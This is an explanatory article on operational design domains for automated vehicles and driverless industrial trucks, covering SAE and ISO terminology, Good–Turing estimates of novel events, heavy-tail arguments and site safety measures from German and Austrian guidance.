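# Operational design domains: deciding where autonomous vehicles and machines can work safely

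## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers designed an automated driving system: particular roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic. The term comes from road vehicles, but the idea applies to any machine that moves among people and objects without a driver.

A driverless truck that shifts trailers between loading docks in a fenced yard needs limits beyond the fence, even though it moves slowly, the gate keeps the public out, and the site manager can order everyone on foot to stay on a painted walkway. Its designers may have assumed that its cameras can see the painted lines, but snow can cover them. They may also have assumed that nobody walks between the docks, but a visiting driver might do so while looking for a toilet. Unless someone has written those assumptions down, the site manager cannot know which conditions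 to maintain.

The operator of a city robotaxi service chooses the streets, hours and weather in which to send the cars out, because it cannot keep cyclists or fog off the streets. That choice depends on a statement of what the cars can handle. The stated limits for the city are mostly a list of things to watch for, whereas those for the yard are mostly a list of things to maintain.

### The driving task and the levels

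Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. It is published by SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries. J3016 starts from the driving task (in full, the "dynamic driving task"), which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic, including steering, accelerating, braking, watching the surroundings, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task doesn't include choosing a destination or deciding when to set off. For example, a dispatcher decides whether to send a truck out on a night when snow is forecast, so part of the work of keeping a vehicle inside its domain happens before it sets off.

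An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking is not an ADS, because it acts only for a moment. A system that steers and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead while a person watches the road is not an ADS either, because watching the road is part of the driving task.

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, by how the driving is divided between the system and a person. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed at the same time, while a driver supervises it and immediately corrects its mistakes. At Level 3 an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task, and the person in the driver's seat becomes a fallback user, who may look away from the road but must take over when the system issues a request. The system keeps driving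 for at least several seconds after that request. At Level 4 the ADS also handles its own failures and departures from the domain, so anyone aboard is a passenger and may be asleep. A Level 5 system has no restricted domain and can drive anywhere in its region of the world that a typically skilled person could reasonably drive, though it would still pull over for a white-out or a flooded road.

A level describes little beyond this division of labour. The manufacturer assigns it as a statement of design intent, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could settle it conclusively. A higher level does not mean a more sophisticated system. Driverless people movers and airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers and out of the weather. A Level 3 feature that has to cope with mixed traffic and rain on an open road is harder to engineer.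 *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters, 2024) illustrates the same point with two Level 4 vehicles, only one of which can drive at night. An accurate description of a system therefore needs both its level and its ODD.

Strictly, J3016 applies only to roads that the public can use, which excludes a closed yard. Its vocabulary still works well enough elsewhere. SAE International's own examples include a military base and a seaport, and Betz and colleagues cite work that extends the levels to heavy machinery that both drives and handles loads.

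### The definition, part by part

SAE International defines an ODD as the conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving automation system "or feature thereof". These conditions can include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics.

The definition includes the phrase "or feature thereof" because one car may have several features, such as a motorway pilot and a valet-parking function, each with its own ODD. Each feature has exactly one ODD, which may include many variables, and the feature works as designed only when all of them are within their limits. One example in J3016 is a commercial truck that collects parts at a seaport and delivers them to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its ODD consists of the port, the prescribed roads and daylight. At dusk the truck is outside its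 ODD even if it is still on the prescribed route.

"Presence or absence" means that an ODD can require some things and exclude others. A motorway feature, for example, may need clear lane markings and no roadworks. The list of examples is also open-ended. If a yard truck's sensors cannot cope with steam from a nearby vent, its ODD should include a condition on steam, even though J3016 does not mention it.

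An ODD records the conditions that the makers designed a system for, and their reasons for choosing those conditions need not be technical. SAE International notes that a manufacturer may also set the boundary based on revenue or its own risk management. For example, a robotaxi company might leave out a suburb that its cars could handle because too few people there would pay for a ride.

Levels 1 to 4 all have limited domains, but who is responsible for staying within them depends on the level. At Level 2, the driver decides whether the conditions suit the system. Designers of Level 3 and Level 4 features are supposed to build that check into the system, so that it does not start outside its ODD and responds when the vehicle is about to leave it.

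### The system, the place and the moment

Two other terms sound like ODD, and people confuse all three. *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) defines them. The target operational domain is the set of real conditions in the place where the system will work. The current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment.

Suppose a maker designs a truck for light rain only, which ISO defines as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. A haulier wants to run it between a port and a warehouse on a coast where autumn storms bring 10 millimetres an hour. At ten in the morning, drizzle is falling at 1 millimetre an hour, and by noon the rain has increased to 6.

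| Domain | What it describes | Rain in the example | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The system | Below 2.5 mm an hour | A new design decision by the maker |
| Target operational domain | The place | From dry to 10 mm an hour | Another route, or no trips in storms |
| Current operational domain | The moment | 1 mm an hour at ten, 6 at noon | The weather |

The truck is inside its ODD at ten but outside it at noon because of the rain. The truck and the route have not changed, and the haulier had every reason to expect rain this heavy.

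Let *O* be the set of all combinations of conditions in the ODD, *T* the set that the place can produce, and *c* the combination that holds now. As far as conditions go, the system is operating normally when *c* is in *O*. Planning is needed for *T* \ *O*, the combinations that the place can produce but the design does not cover. In the example, this set contains every kind of weather with rain of 2.5 millimetres an hour or more.

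ISO's text is inconsistent about how *O* and *T* relate. It describes the target domain as often the larger of the two, then expects the ODD of any system working in a place to be the larger, and finally allows either, depending on the design. In general, neither has to contain the other. The truck's ODD may include desert heat that never occurs on the coast, while the coast has storms that the ODD leaves out. The unused heat tolerance does no harm, but the storms must be handled. The haulier can cancel trips, the maker can extend the design, or the truck can recognise heavy rain and respond to it. ISO also concedes that no practical ODD will list everything that can happen in a real place. *T* \ *O* will therefore include things that nobody thought to write down.

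Even reference works mix up the terms. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated mobility, lists both "current operational domain" and "target operational domain" as synonyms for ODD. A haulier who took that literally would assume the truck's specification described the actual conditions on the coast, and would see no reason to measure the rain there.

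### Leaving the domain

An ODD exit is the moment when current conditions stop satisfying the ODD. In the example, this happens when the rain reaches 2.5 millimetres an hour, some time between ten and noon.

In practice, the boundaries of an ODD are seldom so clear. SAE International describes a motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the car meets a short stretch where the lines have worn away, it keeps driving by using its map and the vehicle in front. When it later meets a longer stretch, it issues a request to the fallback user. SAE International says the short gap is not necessarily an exit from the ODD. This is sensible for driving but logically awkward, because the required lines were missing both times. ISO allows the maker to write the tolerance into the ODD, for instance by permitting heavy rain for up to two minutes, so that the exit again happens at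 a definite moment.

Fallback is the response to an ODD exit or an equipment failure, and who performs it depends on the level of automation. If the truck is a Level 3 vehicle, a person takes the wheel at the system's request and may drive on to the warehouse through the rain, since the ODD limits only the system. If it is a Level 4 vehicle with an empty cab, the ADS has to bring it to a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The driving needed to reach that state is called the minimal risk manoeuvre.

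A minimal risk condition can still be dangerous. Depending on the vehicle, the fault and the road, it might be a halt in the lane, a stop on the hard shoulder or a return to the depot. A truck stopped in a live lane in heavy rain is stable, but other vehicles could hit it. The manoeuvre may also take place outside the ODD, since heavy rain can set in before the truck has stopped. SAE International accepts this for the duration of the fallback. Designers must therefore ensure that the system can stop safely in conditions in which they never meant it to keep driving.

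### What an ODD does not tell you

A robotaxi's service map is only part of its ODD, though news reports tend to treat the two as the same. The geofence, the digital boundary around that map, is one condition among many, as the port truck's daylight limit shows. Under ISO's rules, an ODD that names a zone includes everything inside it unless the writer explicitly excludes it. An ODD that specifies only a geofence is therefore very broad, even though it looks cautious. If an operator only draws a line around a city centre, the ODD includes flooded underpasses and school gates at pick-up time.

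An ODD does not show that a system is safe. Readers may think it does partly because ISO's introduction refers to conditions in which an ADS can perform the driving task "safely". But a maker can include "light rain" in a specification before the vehicle has ever driven in it. SAE International states that its taxonomy implies no judgement of performance. In *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, its voluntary guidance from 2017, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asks developers to define the ODD and to have a documented process for testing and validating the system within it. The ODD sets out what the evidence of safety has to cover but does not supply that evidence. It is also wrong to assume that a system must be dangerous outside its ODD. Sometimes it is, but sometimes the maker has only declined to make a claim about those conditions.

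The width of its domain is a poor basis for ranking a system, because a wider ODD is useful only if it covers conditions that occur where the system operates. Extending the truck's rain limit to 12 millimetres an hour would stop rain from taking it outside its ODD on that coast. Extending the ODD to sandstorms would achieve nothing there and would add to the work of showing that the truck is safe. That work grows quickly because conditions combine. Three yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness and people on foot, make eight combinations, and adding snow and roadworks makes 32. The 2017 guidance presents a confined ODD as a legitimate way to begin, because it lets a developer put off the harder driving problems. Betz and colleagues add that a system with a broad domain is not necessarily mature. A one-off research vehicle might drive itself across a whole city under a safety concept that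 would never scale, while a system with a narrower domain already has a licence and paying customers. They propose describing every system by its level, domain and readiness together.

### How the standards developed

The first edition of J3016, in 2014, used the term "driving modes" instead of ODD. SAE International later dropped that term as imprecise because it left out many of the conditions that matter. The US guidance of 2017 adopted SAE International's terms and described the ODD as the "where" and "when" of a system's operation. Under that guidance, an ODD should cover at least road types, geographic area, speed range, environmental conditions such as weather and daylight, and any other constraints.

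That was enough for a conversation between a developer and a regulator, but too loose for comparing two systems or generating tests. In August 2020, the British Standards Institution (BSI) published PAS 1883, its first taxonomy for specifying an ODD (Willis, 2020, *New BSI taxonomy to help fast-track safe automated driving*). PAS 1883 informed the international standard, ISO 34503, which followed in August 2023 and sorts conditions into scenery, environment and moving elements. Since the British document no longer needed to be a specification, BSI (2025) reissued it as PAS 1883:2025, a guide to using ISO 34503, with more examples and without the material that the international standard had replaced.

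The older texts are also being revised. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2023), a project notice from the German standards body DIN, says that work on a successor to the joint ISO and SAE edition of J3016 began in August 2023. In the United States, NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* sets out a plan to replace the 2017 guidance chapter by chapter, with public comment on each draft. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) notes that developers update ODDs over a vehicle's life, often starting small, slow and local. When the agency exempts automated vehicles from federal safety standards, it can now attach operating terms and revise them as the ODD changes. Previously, it fixed one set of terms for the vehicle's whole life.

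## Judging whether an environment is predictable enough

Before engineers write down an ODD, somebody has to judge the environmental predictability of the place where the machine will work, meaning how far people can know, bound and observe the situations the machine will meet before those situations matter. Predictability is usually a good guide to whether a place is safe to automate, but the exceptions are serious, and an assessor who relies on a general impression of order will miss them.

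### Six questions for an assessor

Several different properties make a fenced yard feel more predictable than a street, and an assessor can separate them by asking six questions. The table gives typical answers for four places, but real sites vary, and a badly run warehouse can be less predictable than a well-run port.

| Question | Warehouse aisle | Container yard | Motorway | City street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
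| Who can enter? | Trained staff and a few visitors | Port staff, crane crews and outside hauliers | Any licensed driver, and people on foot after a breakdown | Anyone, including small children and dogs |
| How many kinds of object and behaviour occur? | Few: pickers, pallets, forklifts, spilled goods | Dozens, many of them large machines | Few manoeuvres, plus debris and roadworks | Too many to list |
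| How fast do conditions change? | Layout over weeks, but a picker can step out within a second | Stacks by the hour, weather within minutes | Traffic can stop within seconds | Within a second or two, all day |
| Can sensors detect the change in time? | Usually, except at blind aisle ends | Often, but stacks block the view | Only with a range of well over 100 metres | Often not, because parked vehicles hide people |
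| Are there enforced rules? | Yes, by the employer | Yes, though visiting drivers know them less well | Yes, and drivers keep most of them | Yes, but people break them constantly |
| Is stopping safe? | Nearly always | Usually, away from cranes and rail tracks | Seldom in a live lane | Often, but not on a tram track or in front of an ambulance |

Control over entry affects the answers to most of the other questions. A manager who controls entry can train the people who enter and send away those who ignore the rules, although the rules help only to the extent that people follow them.

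How fast an environment changes matters only in relation to the vehicle's sensors and speed. A vehicle that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops in about 2 metres from 10 km/h, 26 metres from 50 km/h and 128 metres from 120 km/h. If a person steps out from behind a container 10 metres ahead, the vehicle travelling at 10 km/h can stop in time, but at 50 km/h it will hit them.

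Scoring each answer and adding up the scores doesn't work, because one bad answer can outweigh five good ones. A motorway does better than a city street on most rows, since the traffic all moves one way and drivers do much the same thing for hours. But a driverless truck that meets something it cannot handle on a motorway may have nowhere safe to stop.

### Theories of regular environments

The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby explained in the 1950s why the number of kinds matters. His law of requisite variety is about regulators, meaning anything that keeps important quantities steady against disturbances. According to Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a summary of Ashby's 1956 textbook, a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as the situation can present states. A reference entry, *The Law of Requisite Variety*, gives the law as a formula:

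V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the responses, and K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs. V(E) is the variety left over in the quantities that matter. Engineers can measure variety in bits, so eight possibilities count as three bits and four count as two.

Suppose a yard truck can meet eight kinds of disturbance, each needing its own response, but has only four responses. The outcome will then vary by at least one bit, which means the truck will end up in at least two different states, and one of those may be a collision. The maker can fix this by adding responses. The site manager can also fix it with buffering, such as a high kerb that keeps the truck off the walkway whatever its software does.

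The same entry, *The Law of Requisite Variety*, raises the objection that a bacterium copes with a complex environment full of food and poisons, although it can only move about more or move about less. Ashby's arithmetic applies only when different disturbances need different responses, and sometimes a single response covers many of them. A slow vehicle in a yard can stop for a dropped pallet, a lost driver or a stray dog. Stopping on a motorway can cause a crash, so a vehicle there needs more responses even though it meets fewer kinds of disturbance.

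Economists came to study regularity by asking which jobs computers replace. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers substitute for workers in tasks that follow explicit rules and complement them in nonroutine problem-solving and complex communication. Moving a trailer from one numbered bay to another is close to a rule-following task. Economists who later used the same categories classed driving a truck through city traffic as a manual task that demands adaptability.

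Robotaxis have since weakened that classification. Their developers trained software on examples instead of writing an explicit rule for every situation in a city, and some developers expect general-purpose driving systems to manage in far less regular places. The 2003 account still explains why machines entered warehouses long before they entered streets. But for a trained system, the assessor has to ask whether the place has regularities the system can learn, and whether the system has had the chance to learn them.

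In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein studied a similar question about people, asking why professional intuition is sometimes marvellous and sometimes flawed. They concluded that its quality depends on how predictable the environment is and on the person's opportunity to learn its regularities. Collins explains in *Expertise* that they call an environment "valid" when the relationship between cues and outcomes is stable. Chess has high validity and the stock market has low validity.

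A valid environment can still be uncertain. Poker is the standard example, because a good player doesn't know the next card but does know which bets pay off over time. Similarly, nobody can be sure whether a pedestrian at a kerb will cross, but her pace and where she is looking are useful cues. A street may therefore have more learnable structure than the number of things on it suggests.

Opportunities to learn are harder to find. A vehicle can pass a parked van a thousand times without a child running out, and those trips provide almost no information about what happens when one does. Kahneman and Klein were writing about people, so applying their conditions to machines is an analogy, but it fits automated driving well in one respect, because the most important events provide the least feedback.

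### Estimating novelty from an event log

Suppose an operator has run a vehicle at a site for some months, with a safety driver, and has logged every event the vehicle had to respond to. Each event has a type, such as "forklift crosses from the left" or "pallet in the lane". The assessor wants to know how likely the next event is to be of a type not in the log.

While breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, Alan Turing worked out a method for estimating the probability that an unknown three-letter sequence in the current Enigma key had been used before. McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that each key included such a sequence, taken from a book. The person choosing it was likely to reuse an old one, perhaps from the top of a page where the binding had creased.

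I. J. Good published the method, with his colleague Turing's permission, in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953). He wrote mostly about animals but mentioned accident proneness as another use. If a random sample contains *N* animals, and *n*₁ species appear exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a species not yet in the sample is approximately *n*₁/*N*.

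This is because if an event chosen at random from the log had arrived last, its type would have been new only if no other event in the log shared it. That is true of exactly *n*₁ of the *N* events.

Two illustrative logs, one from a yard and one from a city street, each contain 10,000 events. In the yard log, 12 event types appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next event will be of a new type is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. The street log has 600 such types, which gives 6%. If each vehicle handles 200 events in a shift, the yard vehicle will meet a new type about once every four shifts, while the street vehicle will meet about 12 per shift.

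The Good–Turing rule is more reliable than the measure most people would use, which is the time since the last surprise. A site manager who says "nothing odd has happened for three weeks" is using that measure. *STADS* (2018) applies the rule to fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths through one program had occurred exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would find a new path. This estimate stayed fairly steady, while estimates based on the time since the last discovery jumped by up to four orders of magnitude within seconds.

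### What the estimate assumes

The rule's main assumption is that the future resembles the log. McAllester and Schapire formally require the events to be independent draws from one fixed distribution. A log that runs from May to August contains no ice, and a new customer can bring new trailers and drivers who have never seen the site. Forecasts can fail when the sampling changes. In the fuzzing study, a related formula predicted that the tests would reach 71.7% of the program's statements at 15 minutes, but they reached 83.3% because the fuzzer had adapted its choice of inputs.

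The independence assumption also fails. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) list surprises that affect many vehicles at once, including blizzards, clock changes and unfamiliar-looking pedestrians at Halloween. An assessor can check for some of these failures by calculating the estimate from the first half of a log and then counting the new types at the start of the second half. A 6% estimate implies about 30 new types in the next 500 events. If there are 80, the place has changed or the log was never representative.

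The result also depends on how finely the assessor divides events into types. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) grouped recordings of German motorway traffic into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They then simulated how many scenarios a dataset would need for 95% confidence that it contained every category, plus a hypothetical extra one with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. It would need about 3,900 scenarios with 64 categories and about 30,000 with 128, so their training set of 9,841 was large enough for 64 categories but far too small for 128.

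Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found the same effect in data from wearable motion sensors. They divided 1,533 stretches of recording into 14 states by activity alone, and into 78 when they added the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement. In a second dataset, divided still more finely, about 95% of the probability fell on states with fewer than five examples. They got the same 95% from 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and concluded that poor coverage is a general property of machine learning in use. The agreement is weak evidence for that, because a small sample split finely enough will always have few examples in each state.

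The assessor should therefore put two events in the same type if the vehicle should do the same thing in both and would have the same time to do it. The assessor should define the types before looking at the counts, then check every type that appears only once for labelling mistakes, because a dozen such mistakes would double the yard's figure.

Ten thousand events may also be too few for a precise estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the rule's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61 divided by the number of events. With 10,000 events, the typical error in that worst case is about 0.8 percentage points, which is small next to an estimate of 6% but more than six times an estimate of 0.12%. A log with so few one-off types probably comes from a distribution much easier to estimate than the worst one, so the real error is likely to be smaller. An assessor who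 wants a guarantee can use McAllester and Schapire's upper limit, which holds for any distribution. At 95% confidence it adds about nine percentage points to either estimate, and reducing that margin to a tenth of a point would take roughly 85 million events. An assessor can therefore use the rule to compare sites and follow a trend, but not to certify that a site is free of surprises.

### The heavy tail

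Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues that if new types of surprise keep turning up, fixing each one as it appears may achieve very little. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles.

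In one world there are 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once every 100 million miles. Over a billion miles of driving, the developers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the other world there are 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once every 100 billion miles. Over the same distance, the developers again see about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds, so they see only 1% of the kinds. Fixing all of those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

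The Good–Turing rule can distinguish the two worlds. In the world with 100 kinds of surprise, almost certainly none would appear only once in a log of 1,000 surprises, so the estimate would be zero. In the other world, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be 99%. A developer who keeps a separate log of surprises can therefore find out whether fixing them one at a time is likely to work.

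Koopman's second world is an extreme case of a heavy tail, in which a very large number of rare kinds of event together make up a substantial share of all events. Koopman puts a question mark after the claim that the real world is like this, but there is some evidence that it is. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of simulated driving into 175 classes. The 15 most common classes contained three quarters of the segments, so a developer who perfected only those would still have to deal with the other 28,647 segments, spread across 160 classes. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a type of power law fits the variation in both human and automated driving, especially in the long tail. Extremes are much more common under a power law than under a bell curve. This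 law has only one or two parameters, which could help engineers simulate rare behaviour by familiar vehicles, though not objects that nobody has thought of.

The arithmetic also assumes that each fix removes one kind of surprise, but some fixes remove many. A car that slows down for any object it cannot identify has dealt with sofas, kangaroos and fallen signs. If each of the 1,000 fixes removed 50 related kinds, with no overlap, half of the 100,000 would be gone and the distance between surprises would double. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman accepts that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help, but doubts that it will be enough. He adds that vehicles will need to be able to detect when they are facing a surprise.

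Other fixes don't remove the hazard. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, points to a school district that tried without success to help train the cars of Waymo, a robotaxi company, to stop for school buses. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) also warns that, with a heavy tail of rare hazards, it may not be economically feasible to find enough of the unknown ones for high confidence, even when all the known ones are under control. A developer can't establish safety just by driving more, either, because proving a low crash rate takes too many miles.

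How heavy the tail of rare surprises is matters more than how many surprises the developers have fixed. A closed site can have a short tail because someone limits what comes in. Nobody can do that on a public road, where new kinds of surprises also keep appearing.

### Where predictability misleads

Predictability depends on the machine as well as the place. Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the world. His team found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had not included rain or construction zones. That system would have had trouble detecting workers in a yard where everyone wears a yellow high-visibility jacket, even though the yard would look uniform to a manager.

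Ordinary things can also combine in ways the machine has not learned. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign is a pedestrian, but a person holding up a stop sign on a loose pole is probably a road worker, and the vehicle must wait until they turn the sign round. A log that records "person" and "stop sign" as separate types would have the same entries in both cases. A machine cannot log what it never detected, so an assessor should compare its log with a human observer's notes or with footage from separate cameras.

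A routine site can also have rare, severe hazards that have not yet appeared in its log. If an event has not happened in 10,000 logged events, its true frequency could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At 200 events a shift, that is about once every 17 shifts. The yard's log may contain no case of a worker falling from a trailer into the truck's path, but that is little evidence that it won't happen next month. Koopman compares such events to a lottery jackpot, which is the most important outcome in the game but would probably not appear in a record of a million tickets. Good–Turing doesn't solve this problem, because it counts a new colour of pallet and a falling worker equally.

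An unpredictable place can be tolerable if speeds are low and stopping is safe. A small delivery robot on a busy pavement meets prams, skateboards and drunk people, and cannot predict any of them well, but it moves at walking pace and can stop almost at once without endangering anyone. The energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed, so the same vehicle carries 25 times as much energy at 50 km/h as at 10 km/h. Energy also grows with mass, so low speed alone does not make an unpredictable place safe. A loaded truck at walking pace can still crush someone against a dock.

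### A decision rule

To decide whether a place is predictable enough, an assessor can combine novelty with severity and time to respond. Let *λ* be the number of events an hour and *u* the Good–Turing estimate. Let *q* be the share of new events that leave the vehicle too little time to respond, and *w* the average harm when that happens. The expected harm from novelty in each hour is then:

*λ* × *u* × *q* × *w*

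The assessor cannot get *q* from the log, because the events in question have not happened yet, but can estimate it by going along the route and comparing, at each point, the distance at which the sensors can detect any solid object with the distance the vehicle needs to stop. This comparison works even for objects that the software cannot identify, but not for hazards that do not look like obstacles, such as a flooded dip or a hand-held stop sign. Those hazards need a separate estimate.

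With invented numbers, the rule can rank two places in the opposite order from a general impression:

| | Yard truck | Pavement robot |
|---|---|---|
| Events an hour | 25 | 25 |
| Chance that an event is of a new type | 0.12% | 6% |
| New types an hour | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Share that leave too little time | 5%, at blind corners between stacks | 0.1% |
| Hours between new events that come too late | About 667 | About 667 |
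| Likely harm | Crushing, possibly fatal | A bruise |

Novel situations arise 50 times as often on the pavement as in the yard, yet both machines meet situations they can't handle equally often, and only the truck is likely to kill someone. The yard's problem is its blind corners, where the operator could slow the truck or the manager could use site controls to keep people away. More test driving would do little, because the estimated rate of novel situations in the yard is already low.

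Types of situation that the machine has met only a few times call for some of the same caution as new ones. Pal and colleagues propose a measure that covers both. It takes every state with fewer than a chosen number of examples, multiplies its probability by a weight for risk, and adds up the results. In their illustration, the threshold is 150 examples. Walking contributes nothing because it has 307 examples, while a forward fall, with 122 examples and the highest weight, contributes a good deal. An assessor could likewise require more examples of a person near the wheels than of a misplaced cone.

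In practice, the assessment could go in this order:

1. List the severe events that anyone can imagine at the site, whether or not they are in the log. If the vehicle could not respond to one in time, do not run it there until someone has removed the hazard, slowed the vehicle or excluded those conditions from the ODD. Only a physical reason why the event cannot happen, such as a wall, justifies skipping this step.
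2. Estimate the expected harm from everything else, using a cautious figure for novelty. Compare it with the level that the operator and the regulator have agreed to accept.
3. If the harm is too high, look for the factor that is easiest to change. Lower speeds reduce both *q* and *w*, while closing a gate reduces *u*.
4. Repeat the assessment when the season, the layout, the traffic or the vehicle's software changes, because the old log may no longer resemble the future.

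## Making a logistics site more predictable

A site manager can reduce the expected harm from novel situations by, for example, closing a gate or lowering a speed limit. Such measures cost money and take up floor space, and they work only while people maintain them.

### What an operator can change

The precautions a site needs depend largely on who may enter. DGUV's *Automated driving vehicles on company premises* (2026), guidance from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, divides company land into three kinds. Where traffic resembles that of a public road, automated vehicles must meet the requirements for public roads, or the operator must achieve comparable safety another way. Where only authorised people and vehicles may enter, the operator must instruct those people at least once a year and keep a written record. Where people normally have no access, walls or guards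 must keep them out.

DGUV treats a site as similar to a public road, even if it has barriers and compulsory registration, when it has no special rules for automated vehicles and the operator does not limit entry to a defined group. A yard that any haulier's driver can enter after signing in may therefore be in this category. The manager can change that by restricting who comes in, teaching them the rules, and requiring high-visibility clothing or transponders that report each person's position.

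The operator can also restrict where the vehicles go, which reduces how much they have to perceive. DGUV ranks sites from 1 to 5 by how freely the vehicles move, a scale unrelated to SAE International's levels of automation.

| Movement | What the vehicle must detect |
|---|---|
| 1. One fixed lane, such as a wire in the floor | Obstacles in the direction of travel, with their distance and speed |
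| 2. Several fixed lanes | Also obstacles on all sides, and their size |
| 3. A one-way corridor | Also their position and acceleration |
| 4. A two-way corridor | Also the direction in which each one is heading |
| 5. Free movement in an open area | Also damage to the ground |

Making a corridor one-way also removes the need for a rule about which way to swerve when two vehicles meet head-on. For crossings, AUVA's *Fahrerlose Transportsysteme und mobile Roboter* (2023), the Austrian accident insurer's guide to driverless transport systems and mobile robots, describes a method like railway signalling. The first vehicle to request the crossing reserves it, and the second waits at a stop line until the first has left. The same reservation can operate traffic lights or barriers for people and forklifts. DGUV rules out a general right of way for automated vehicles in corridors or open areas,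 so they must be able to give way.

Speed limits follow from stopping distances. According to AUVA, driverless vehicles in factories and warehouses usually travel at up to about 2 metres per second and brake gently, at around 0.5 metres per second squared. At that deceleration, the braking distance in metres equals the square of the speed, so halving the speed from 2 metres per second to 1 shortens the braking distance from 4 metres to 1. DGUV also expects the operator to allow for the obstacle's own movement. It lists typical speeds of 6 km/h for a person on foot, 15 km/h for a cyclist and 30 km/h for another vehicle.

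Markers help a vehicle find its position, but every kind needs some upkeep. A wire under the floor works in damp and dust, whereas dirt and shadows can hide a painted line. A vehicle that navigates by laser should ideally detect at least four reflectors from every point on its route, so staff have to keep pallets from blocking them. Vehicles that rely on a wireless link stop when the signal is too weak, so AUVA recommends measuring coverage before operation starts.

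If the operator cannot rule out potholes or unprotected edges on roads and floors, DGUV requires the vehicle to detect them. For ice, fog, smoke or flooding, the vehicle can detect the condition, someone can tell the vehicle about it, or the operator can slow or stop the traffic. A yard manager whose trucks cannot recognise ice therefore needs a thermometer and someone with the authority to stop work.

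### The zones for driverless industrial trucks

ISO 3691-4 is the main international standard for automated vehicles in warehouses and factories. The current edition, *Industrial trucks* (2023), covers driverless trucks ranging from small robots that fit under a shelf to automated forklifts. ISO includes site preparation in the standard because site conditions strongly affect how safely a truck can work.

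ISO uses several kinds of zone:

| Zone | Meaning | Effect on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Operating zone | The defined area in which a truck works | Full rated speed, if there is enough clearance and the truck is detecting people |
| Operating hazard zone | A part of the operating zone where a person could be exposed to a hazard, such as a tight gap or a loading point | Very low speed if person detection is off |
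| Restricted zone | An enclosed space meant to keep out unauthorised people | Trained people may still be present, so the truck cannot assume an empty path |
| Confined zone | An enclosed space meant to keep everyone out | The enclosure protects people while it stays closed |

A fifth term, "public zone", means a space open to people without training. The ISO standard does not cover the additional hazards of trucks designed for such spaces.

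*ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, reproduces two of the 2020 edition's combinations of clearance, detection and speed. In both, the truck has more than 0.5 metres of clearance from any fixed structure ahead and on each side. It may travel at its full rated speed while person detection is active. If detection is muted, the area becomes an operating hazard zone, the speed limit drops to 0.3 metres per second, and the operator must add floor markings or extra warnings.

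A truck may need to mute its detection near a rack or a loading station because it would otherwise treat the structure as an obstacle and stop. At 0.3 metres per second and AUVA's gentle deceleration, the truck can brake in about 9 centimetres. But a 50-metre stretch would take nearly three minutes at that speed, compared with 25 seconds at 2 metres per second, so muting is practical only over short distances.

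The electronics that detect people and control the brakes must reach "performance level d", which AUVA explains as a probability of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. In a fleet of 50 trucks that each run 6,000 hours a year, a function at this level would fail dangerously about once every 3 to 33 years across the fleet. A failure would injure someone only if a person were in the way.

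Those figures cover equipment failures, but a truck in perfect order can still hit someone. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) quotes the 2020 edition's rule on detection, which requires a truck to stop before it touches a stationary person but excludes a person who steps into its path or moves towards it. If a picker steps out 1 metre ahead of a truck that needs 4 metres to stop, the truck can comply with the rule and still hit her. The site has to prevent that collision, for example with a rail at the end of the aisle or a speed limit below 1 metre per second near the aisle end.

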